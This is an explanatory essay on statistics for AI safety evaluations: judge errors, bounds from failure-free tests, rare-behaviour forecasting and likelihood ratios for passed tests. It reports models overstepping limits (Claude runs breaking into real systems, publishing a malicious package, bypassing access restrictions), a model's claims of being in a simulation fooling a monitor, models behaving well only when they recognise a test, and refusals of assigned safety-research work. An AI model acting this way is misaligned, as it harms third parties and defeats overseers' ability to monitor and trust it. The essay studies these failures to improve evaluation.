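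In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). It separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. In the worked example, the uncertainty in how often the agent gets flagged is 0.26 points for these 100 scenarios and 0.81 points for the wider population of similar scenarios. Both figures are correct, but they describe different quantities, and a developer can make the reported range about three times narrower by switching from the second to the first.

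The choice of which sources of uncertainty to count can decide whether two models differ significantly. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Messing found something similar on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

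NIST also recommends a family of statistical models close to the UK institute's, and found that they gave narrower intervals than simple averages for 22 language models. Part of the narrowing comes from running each question more times, which also narrows the interval under a simpler method. The rest depends on the statistical models' additional assumptions. Relying on these assumptions can be legitimate, and NIST says evaluators can partly check them, but a reviewer should look for those checks before accepting that part of the narrowing.

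### Errors made by the judge

AI judges can agree with people about equally often and still give very different failure rates. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the instructions and models used to judge toxic text. Accuracy rarely changed much, but detailed instructions reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the judge model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. A stricter judge misses fewer real cases but raises more false alarms, and these effects can cancel out in the accuracy figure.

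A judge's errors don't cancel out in a failure rate. If the judge in the worked example had a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would flag about 40 of 2,000 runs even if the agent never misbehaved. An evaluator therefore needs to know the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. This is useful for alignment tests, where a judge may catch crude sabotage but miss subtle sabotage. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* gives a framework for measuring a judge's reliability in the same analysis that answers the main research question.

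Rerunning the same judge is an easy but weak check, because changing the judge or its instructions can affect the result far more. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites an experiment in which Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each with their randomness set to zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, mostly on close calls.

Messing measured how much different sources contribute to the uncertainty in a safety evaluation by having three judges grade 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that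 included these sources.

More data can make an interval less likely to contain the true value. Messing calculated intervals from one judge with one set of instructions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Their coverage fell to 78% at 2,000 comparisons because the interval kept shrinking around that one judge's average. Using several judges helps: on the safety benchmark, three judges with three versions of the instructions roughly halved the projected standard error at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the cost, reduced it by only another 5%.

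Messing's percentages are rough because they estimate how judges vary from only three judges. The method also measures only whether judges agree. If all of them miss the same kind of deception, the variance will be low but the estimate will be wrong, so someone has to compare their verdicts with reliable human labels.

Even the list of sources depends on the researcher's choices. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, Messing dropped one of five versions of the instructions because it didn't tell models to answer with a letter, which left many answers cut off. The remaining four versions accounted for 2.7% of the variance. If Messing had kept the fifth and marked the cut-off answers wrong, the versions would have accounted for 70%. Dropping it was reasonable, but readers need to know about it.

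A developer can also remove the judge's entries from the budget by reporting "the share of runs that our judge flags" instead of the rate of misbehaviour. JCGM gives an example from electrical measurement, in which the relative uncertainty of a voltage standard is 2 parts in 100 million when stated relative to an agreed reference value, but 40 parts in 100 million in actual volts. JCGM comments that this in effect redefines the quantity being measured.

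### Comparing two models

Many claims of progress concern a difference, such as a new model misbehaving less than the old one. If both models face the same scenarios, some errors cancel out. Miller recommends subtracting the two scores question by question and calculating the standard error of the differences. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

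divided by the number of questions. If the two models' scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance. (Miller's text gives a reduction of a third for this case, but the formula gives a half.)

Some of the judge's errors cancel out too. Suppose the judge in the worked example flagged 3% of the old agent's runs and 2% of the new one's. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate contributes 0.37 points to the uncertainty of the new agent's rate, but less than 0.01 points to the uncertainty of the difference, because false alarms inflate both rates almost equally. A developer can therefore be fairly sure that a model improved without knowing either failure rate precisely.

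This works only if the judge makes the same mistakes with both models. If the new model explains its actions more persuasively, the judge might miss more of its misbehaviour, and the comparison would count this as an improvement. The transfer entry likewise cancels out only if the difference between behaviour in tests and in real use is the same for both models, which is doubtful if the new one is better at recognising tests.

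### Choosing which result to report

All these calculations describe one test, chosen in advance. If a developer runs several versions and reports the best, the published figure will be too good on average. Messing gives the expected size of the error as

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)]\times\sigma$$

where $K$ is the number of versions, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each and the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard bell curve. With ten versions, the first factor is about 1.5. Messing applied the formula to a known case, in which Meta tested 27 private variants of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the top score. Elo points, a rating system from chess, measure performance there. With a single AI judge in place of human voters, picking the best of 27 would add an expected 56 points. Averaging over three judges and five sets of instructions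 reduces this to 32.

Selection can make a failure rate look more precise as well as lower. Suppose the developer in the worked example had ten equally good versions of the test, each with a true flag rate of 2% and a standard error of 0.81 points, and published the lowest result, which would typically be around 1%. The calculated standard error for a rate of 1% is only 0.58 points, so the published range would be too low and too narrow.

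Choosing among metrics causes the same problem. If a developer compares two equally safe models on 20 independent kinds of misbehaviour, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will show a "significant" difference at the usual 95% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that ranking claims hold up only when the analysis both pairs results by question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

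An uncertainty budget for the published run can't show how many versions, judges and metrics the developer tried, or whether it chose the main combination before seeing the results, so the reviewer has to ask. When several versions are equally defensible, the developer can publish the average of their results and the spread between them.

### Entries that are guesses

The transfer entry in the worked example is a guess, yet it makes up almost half of the total variance. An evaluator could fairly object that combining it with measured quantities turns a sound statistical result into an opinion, and that someone else's guess would give a different total.

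But leaving the entry out is the same as setting it to zero. The total would fall to 1.10 points, and the developer would in effect be claiming that the agent misbehaves exactly as often in real use as in the test, which is also a guess and a much less plausible one. JCGM adds that a Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation based on only a few observations. The standard deviation calculated from ten observations is itself uncertain by about 24%, and the one calculated from fifty by 10%.

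This reply shows that the entry shouldn't be zero, but not that it should be 1 point. If the transfer uncertainty were 0.5 points, the total would be 1.21, and if it were 2 points, the total would be 2.28. A useful budget gives the total for several such values. It also lets readers see when an entry changes between reports. A developer who cut this entry from 1 point to 0.5, with no new evidence, would reduce the total far more than by running ten times as many tests on the same scenarios. When a Type B entry dominates, JCGM advises collecting data on it, which the developer could do here by having people grade a sample of real sessions.

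JCGM also warns against counting the same uncertainty twice. For example, if the 100 scenarios already use many different wordings, the spread between them includes the effect of wording, which needs no separate entry. When an analyst knows the direction of an error, JCGM says to correct the estimate and let the range cover only the remaining doubt. So if the developer has good reason to think that the agent behaves better in tests, a symmetrical 1-point entry is wrong, and the developer should raise the estimate of 1.89%.

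An uncertainty budget cannot include errors that nobody has thought of. JCGM acknowledges this and says that a stated uncertainty ultimately depends on the critical analysis and integrity of the people who produce it.

### Towards a metrology of AI

JCGM describes measurement as a comparison with a measurement standard, such as a certified weight. An unbroken chain of calibrations connects a shop's scales to the definition of the kilogram. AI evaluation has no equivalent standard, such as a model certified to deceive its users 2% of the time. Evaluators rely on human labels instead, and people disagree about those labels.

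NIST is building some of the missing parts. In early 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide to automated testing. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST's Metrology Center collects metrics, methods and tools for evaluators but doesn't endorse any of them. Uncertainty budgets seem some way off, since NIST's report on ARIA, a pilot programme for evaluating AI systems, lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the things NIST is still developing.

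Evaluators can borrow some of the checks that laboratories run on their instruments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents a test for changes in a model's behaviour, adapted from an earlier method called the Calibrated Instrument. The earlier method used two of these checks. One is a null test, in which the evaluator compares two samples from the same model, which should show no real difference. The newer method keeps this check. The other is a positive control, in which the evaluator makes a known change and checks that the test detects it.

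A reviewer with access to the data can run a null test on an uncertainty budget. In the worked example, the reviewer would randomly split the 100 scenarios into two halves, compare their flag rates, and repeat this many times. The difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points if the runs were independent, and about 1.6 points if the intra-scenario correlation were 0.3. A result near 1.6 would show that the textbook error is far too small. But this test cannot detect an error that affects both halves equally, such as a judge's blind spot or an agent that behaves better whenever it is being tested.

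## What can be concluded when no failure was seen

Developers like to report tests with no failures, but the textbook formula is useless for such results. A test with no failures does limit how high the failure rate can be, but usually much less tightly than readers expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose each test run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that all $n$ runs are clean is $(1-p)^n$, which falls as $p$ rises. The analyst looks for the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

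$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs would be less than 5%, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*. If one run fails, the 95% bound is about 4.7/*n*.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A model that failed at that rate would fail about 100,000 times in 100 million uses. A developer would need 300 million runs without a failure to show that the expected number of failures in 100 million uses is at most one.

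A Bayesian analyst who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely gets almost the same bound, and can also predict future runs. The probability that the next $m$ runs are clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 3,000 clean runs, this gives about a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will be clean too, and about a 1 in 33,000 chance that the next 100 million will be.

Going from 3,000 clean runs to 30,000 really reduces uncertainty about the failure rate if the runs are independent and resemble actual use. But if the 3,000 runs are 30 repeats of 100 scenarios, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, the same as for 100 runs. The rule of three doesn't apply if a developer trains a model on the few scenarios it failed and the model then passes all of them 3,000 times, because the developer chose those test cases after seeing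 which ones needed fixing.

### Detectors that miss failures

The rule of three assumes that evaluators notice every failure. If a detector catches only a fraction $s$ of failures (its sensitivity), the probability that a run gets flagged is $ps$ rather than $p$, and the bound becomes

$$p\le\frac{3}{ns}$$

If 3,000 runs produce no flags, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.125% with a detector that catches 80% of failures, and 10% with one that catches 1%.

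Evaluators also have to estimate the detector's sensitivity. If it caught 20 of 25 known failures, as the judge in the last section's example did, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is about 62%, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.16%. Each bound could be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined result is only guaranteed to have 90% confidence.

If a monitor catches crude sabotage but never the subtle kind, its clean results put no upper limit on how often subtle sabotage happens, however many runs it checked. The same is true of failures that a model avoids only when it recognises a test.

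### Why testing can't show very low rates

Safety engineers encountered these limits decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they began working on the subject because some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

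Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), looked at two possible ways around this. One was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate the fall in a program's failure rate as engineers fix its bugs. They found that these models still require an excessive amount of testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 uses, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in 100 million. Testing each version to that level is feasible, but the combined figure depends on independence, and checking for independence at such low rates takes about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of several AI monitors faces the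 same difficulty.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, distinguished between achieving a level of reliability and demonstrating it. They thought that demonstrating it was more often beyond the state of the art. A program might well fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody could know that from tests. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels that assessors can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most demanding safety class, but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

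Language models are in one way easier to test than aircraft software, because a developer can run millions of short conversations in parallel. Three billion test conversations would be expensive but feasible for a service that answers billions of queries a day. But if an agent's task takes ten hours, showing that it fails less than once in a million tasks would take three million runs, or more than 3,000 years of agent time. The developer would replace the model long before finishing the test in any normal way, and would then need an argument for why the old model's clean runs are evidence about the new one.

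### Priors that do the work of data

An assessor may have reasons for confidence besides testing, such as knowing how engineers built the system or how similar systems have performed. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge in the prior, but the prior must be a probability distribution over every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend the whole distribution.

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs they are willing to defend. The analyst then finds which of the priors that fit those beliefs gives the most pessimistic result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing the method. Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others have developed it since.

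In an invented example, an assessor is 90% confident that a model never carries out a certain kind of sabotage and has no further belief that they could defend. The model then completes 3,000 clean runs, and the developer wants to claim that the sabotage rate is below some bound $b$. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% on a rate just above $b$. If a flawed model had a much higher rate, it would probably have failed during the tests. A rate just above $b$ is high enough to make the claim false but is the most likely of all such rates to produce a clean record. If θ is the initial 90%, the confidence in the claim after $n$ clean runs is therefore at least

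$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

A prior that spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all rates from 0% to 100% looks neutral and makes the calculation easier.

| Claim after 3,000 clean runs | Confidence with the even prior | Confidence with the worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| Rate below 1 in 1,000 | 99.9998% | 99.5% |
| Rate below 1 in 10,000 | 99.997% | 92.4% |
| Rate below 1 in a million | 99.996% | 90.0% |

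Both analyses use the same test runs and start from the same 90% confidence. For the claim of less than one in a million, the doubt falls from 10% to 0.004% under the even prior but barely changes under the worst prior. The drop is so large because the even prior gives a flawed model a 99.9% chance of failing more often than once in 1,000 runs. A clean record is strong evidence against a flaw like that, but the assessor never said that flaws would be so easy to find. For the rare flaws that matter here, the confidence comes from the prior.

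Even under the worst prior, 3,000 clean runs greatly increase confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that many runs are enough to expose most flaws above that rate. For 99% confidence in a rate below one in a million, the assessor's initial belief roughly halves the testing needed, from 4.6 million clean runs under the rule of three to about 2.4 million.

The result is a lower limit on confidence, so it holds even if nobody believes the worst prior, in which a flawed model must have a failure rate of exactly one in a million. An assessor who finds that prior too pessimistic can add another belief, for example that a flawed model would probably fail at least once in 1,000 runs, and explain why. This tightens the limit for a reason that a reviewer can examine. But CBI can't justify the original 90%. A failure rate of exactly zero is especially hard to defend for language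 models, because they usually pick words at random from a distribution that gives almost every output some probability.

CBI can also be used to predict future runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how Strigini and Povyakalo calculated the smallest probability that a system's next $m$ runs will all succeed. In the example, this lower bound is 97.4% for the next 3,000 runs, but it falls to just over 90% for the next 100 million. The test record therefore supports a modest extension of use, while confidence in a much longer one rests only on the initial belief. A developer could increase use in steps, making each period somewhat larger if the previous one was free of failures. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini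 on "bootstrapping" confidence in this way. The approach is better suited to failures that a developer can detect and survive than to ones that would be catastrophic the first time.

Salako and Zhao extend the conservative approach to doubts about whether test runs are independent. An assessor might be only 80% sure that the runs are independent, and the analyst would then look for the most damaging kind of dependence that the remaining 20% of doubt allows.

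### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

The rule of three uses only whether each run failed. With a language model, evaluators can often also work out how close a run came to failing, and several methods use this to estimate failure rates far below 1/*n*.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's "elicitation probability" as the probability that a model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a refusal every time in a small test might still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. A service that handles more queries than the test included will receive some with higher elicitation probabilities than any in the test, and the method forecasts how high those probabilities will go.

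To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. They assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

$$\ln P(\text{score}>\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. The assumption that the line stays straight comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three types, and a straight line corresponds to the Gumbel type.

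In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and a straight-line extrapolation assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. If the top 0.1% had started at 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be only 0.3%, so a small change in the highest observed values can change the forecast almost sixfold.

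Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. For each of 19 substances, they generated 100,000 queries and made forecasts from subsets of 100 to 1,000. They compared the forecasts with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

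They also tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using multiple-choice questions and 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). When no prompt in the small test had made the model choose the misaligned answer, the forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. This advantage is smaller than the one for dangerous substances. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it does in a long task.

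These forecasts meet the first criterion for a real reduction in uncertainty, since different test results would have changed them. It is unknown whether they meet the second, coverage, because Jones and colleagues give single forecasts and leave uncertainty estimates to later work. A developer who quoted such a forecast as an upper bound would be adding a guarantee that the method doesn't provide.

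The extrapolation could fail for several reasons. Jones and colleagues never extended it beyond three orders of magnitude, and they drew the test queries from the same distribution as the later ones, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. A straight-line fit can also miss a separate cluster of dangerous queries. If one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that reliably switches off a model's refusals, a test with 1,000 queries will probably include none of them, and the jump won't show up in its ten highest scores. Testing agents can also require much more computation. The main experiments used the probability of one specific output, which takes a single pass through the model, but evaluators who want to know how often an agent sabotages a ten-hour task may have to run the whole task many times.

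In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the narrower problem of estimating how likely a model's top choice for the next token is to be one particular token, on inputs from a known distribution. They point out that a sample of *n* inputs almost always gives an estimate of zero if this probability is far below 1/*n*, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. They compared two kinds of method on small language models.

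In importance sampling, the evaluator searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples those more often, and then corrects for the oversampling. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than in the original distribution, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. The estimate is right on average if the search can reach every kind of input that causes the behaviour. If it misses some kinds, the estimate will usually be too low, and the evaluator can't tell from the samples.

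The other method, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs. The evaluator then calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would produce the rare output. This needs no examples of the behaviour, but it assumes that the fitted distribution is still accurate far from any observation. In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

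*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking a rare event into a series of less rare steps. An evaluator might find the 10% of inputs that come closest to producing the output, then the closest 10% of inputs at that level, and so on. Eight such steps would reach a probability of 10⁻⁸ without a sample of 100 million inputs. The method depends on a score that rises gradually as inputs get closer to the behaviour. There is no such score for a secret password, since a model may react to the complete password but not to one with a single wrong letter.

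The paper also introduces a scoring rule for such estimates, under which evaluators do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. The rule is useful because ordinary error measures barely distinguish 10⁻⁵ from 10⁻⁹, a difference that could mean ten failures per million uses rather than one per billion. But scoring an estimate requires a known answer, so evaluators can only check these methods on events common enough to count.

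### Anthropic's search for unauthorised access

Searching old records for failures, as Anthropic did in 2026, is different from running new tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations two days later and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

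In these evaluations, Claude has to break into a simulated computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but some machines at Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, were connected because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which it had broken into real systems. In four of these, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company's systems, so Anthropic counted the six runs as three incidents. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In the last, an internal research model broke into a company's web application.

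Before the review, there were no known incidents. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Since nobody had looked for incidents of this kind, the count of zero gave no upper limit on how many had occurred.

In a letter on 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth. To publish quickly, it had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate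 the incidents independently. The missed set contained a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team (a group that tests for dangerous capabilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and training environments. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

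The rule of three is misleading here because most of the 481 million transcripts came from settings where a break-in was unlikely or impossible. With no new incidents, the rule would give a rate below about one in 160 million, and more transcripts from those settings would lower that figure without adding evidence about risky ones. The July rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, has a similar problem because it combines the chance that a test was misconfigured with the chance that Claude attacked a real system once it was online.

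The second chance can be much higher. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests of Claude Mythos 5 in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, 95% Wilson interval 11% to 35%). This is almost 5,000 times the July figure. The two figures are compatible because the 21% describes one model on one exercise and counts a broader range of actions, but a reader who saw only the July figure could badly misjudge how the model behaves online.

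The searches were better suited to counting the incidents in a fixed set of records. If Anthropic searched every record with a perfect detector, it would know this number exactly. The uncertainty comes from records outside the search and from incidents that the detector missed. In July, the search left out some transcripts. No interval calculated from the 141,006 runs could have allowed for this error, because the missing transcripts weren't among those runs.

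When a search finds no incidents, we can bound how many it missed using the detector's sensitivity $s$, its chance of catching any given incident. If the records contained $N$ incidents and the search had an independent chance $s$ of catching each one, it would miss all of them with probability $(1-s)^N$. The largest $N$ for which this probability is at least 5% is an upper bound on the number missed, with 95% confidence.

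| Sensitivity of the search | Undiscovered incidents it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 90% | Up to 1 |
| 47% | Up to 4 |
| 10% | Up to 28 |
| 1% | Up to 298 |

The number of transcripts doesn't appear in this calculation. Searching 481 million of them made another missed set less likely, but it did not make the detector more sensitive.

The search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence of sensitivity, but four out of four gives a 95% lower bound on sensitivity of only 47%. Even that is optimistic, because Anthropic knew about these incidents when it designed the search, and incidents that are hard to spot are less likely to be known. Claude also reviewed only the transcripts that the first scan flagged, so it never reviewed any that the scan missed because the signs of internet access were unusual.

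Anthropic also ran part of its regular offline monitoring, which is separate from the system used in the search, on the first three incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of its actions. These percentages are shares of actions within one incident, so they can't be used directly as sensitivities in the table. But the search also relied on Claude to review transcripts, so Anthropic would need to check whether the same kind of reasoning could mislead Claude in that role.

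The result is also limited to incidents of "similar or worse severity". A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four incidents, so they don't contradict the September statement, but they show that Claude had done other things of concern.

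Even with these limits, the September search narrowed the uncertainty about serious break-ins in Anthropic's own records, because it covered far more than the July search and could have turned up a fifth incident. To measure how much, Anthropic could plant artificial incidents among the transcripts, including some with emphatic model-written claims that everything is simulated, and count how many the search finds. If it planted 60 and the search found them all, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the search misses no more than about 5% of incidents like them.

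## Asking whether a passed test could have been failed

The bounds in the last section assume that a model misbehaves about as often in tests as in real use. If a misaligned model would have passed anyway, the number of clean runs hardly matters. So before accepting a pass as evidence, the reviewer compares how likely an aligned model would be to pass with how likely a misaligned one would be.

### Likelihood ratios

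The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule uses it to turn the odds before a test into the odds after it. If $H$ is the claim that a model is aligned and $E$ is a pass, then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however difficult or expensive the test was.

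I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, measured evidence by the logarithm of this ratio and called it the weight of evidence. Ten times the base-10 logarithm gives the weight in decibans, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibans and a ratio of 1 is zero. The weights of several pieces of evidence can be added together, but only if the pieces are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false.

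In an invented example, an aligned model passes a test with probability 0.95 and a misaligned one with probability 0.10. A pass is therefore 9.5 times as likely from an aligned model, which is 9.8 decibans of evidence for alignment. Either result would substantially change the estimate of a reviewer who initially put the probability of misalignment at 10%. That probability would fall to 1.2% after a pass and rise to 67% after a failure, which is 18 times as likely from a misaligned model.

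Now suppose that a misaligned model recognises the test with probability 0.6 and then behaves as well as an aligned one. Its chance of passing becomes

$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.10=0.61$$

The ratio drops to 1.56, or 1.9 decibans, and a pass lowers the suspicion only from 10% to 6.7%. A failure would still raise it to 46%. So a test can be good at exposing misalignment but poor at ruling it out.

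Developers usually run several tests, which looks like a solution. If five tests were independent and no model recognised any of them, five passes would give a ratio of 9.5⁵, about 77,000, and the suspicion would fall to about one in 700,000. But a model that can tell one test from real use can probably tell the others too, especially if the same team built them with the same software. If a misaligned model recognises either all the tests or none, with probability $r$ of recognising them, the ratio after $n$ passes is

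$$\frac{0.95^n}{r\times0.95^n+(1-r)\times0.10^n}$$

which approaches $1/r$ as $n$ grows. With $r$ at 0.6, no number of passes can lift it above 1.67.

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises all the tests | Ratio after one pass | Ratio after five passes | Suspicion after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 77,000 | 0.00014% |
| 1% | 8.8 | 100 | 0.11% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.2% |
| 60% | 1.56 | 1.67 | 6.25% |

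The 1% row is the most worrying, because most people would round a 1% chance of shared recognition down to zero, yet it cuts the ratio from 77,000 to 100. Nearly all of the resulting confidence comes from the modelling choice to multiply the five ratios. Other shared weaknesses, such as a judge that misses the same kind of deception in every test, set a similar limit.

### What a test measures

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what its designers want it to measure. A written driving test, for instance, measures knowledge of the rules. A pass is good evidence that somebody knows what the signs mean, but reckless drivers may know the rules too, so the likelihood ratio for the claim that somebody drives safely is close to 1. A reviewer can't judge how strong a result is without saying which claim it should support.

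A model can pass a test without attempting the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do some of the work. A model that openly refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it covertly, so counting refusals as passes would make the upper bound on sabotage look tighter than it is.

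### DeepMind's scheming inability case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running, to cause such harm. It then uses test tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

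This is a sensible way to argue. Showing that a model can't do something is easier than showing that it never would, so DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model is aligned. Because scheming needs both abilities, the conclusion can still hold if DeepMind is wrong about one of them. DeepMind also released its tests and listed some of the defeaters itself, which few developers do.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months assessing the case. For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that the model doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and doesn't reliably show the particular situationally aware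 behaviours tested. They found only weak support for the claims that matter for deployment, that the model lacks these abilities in real use.

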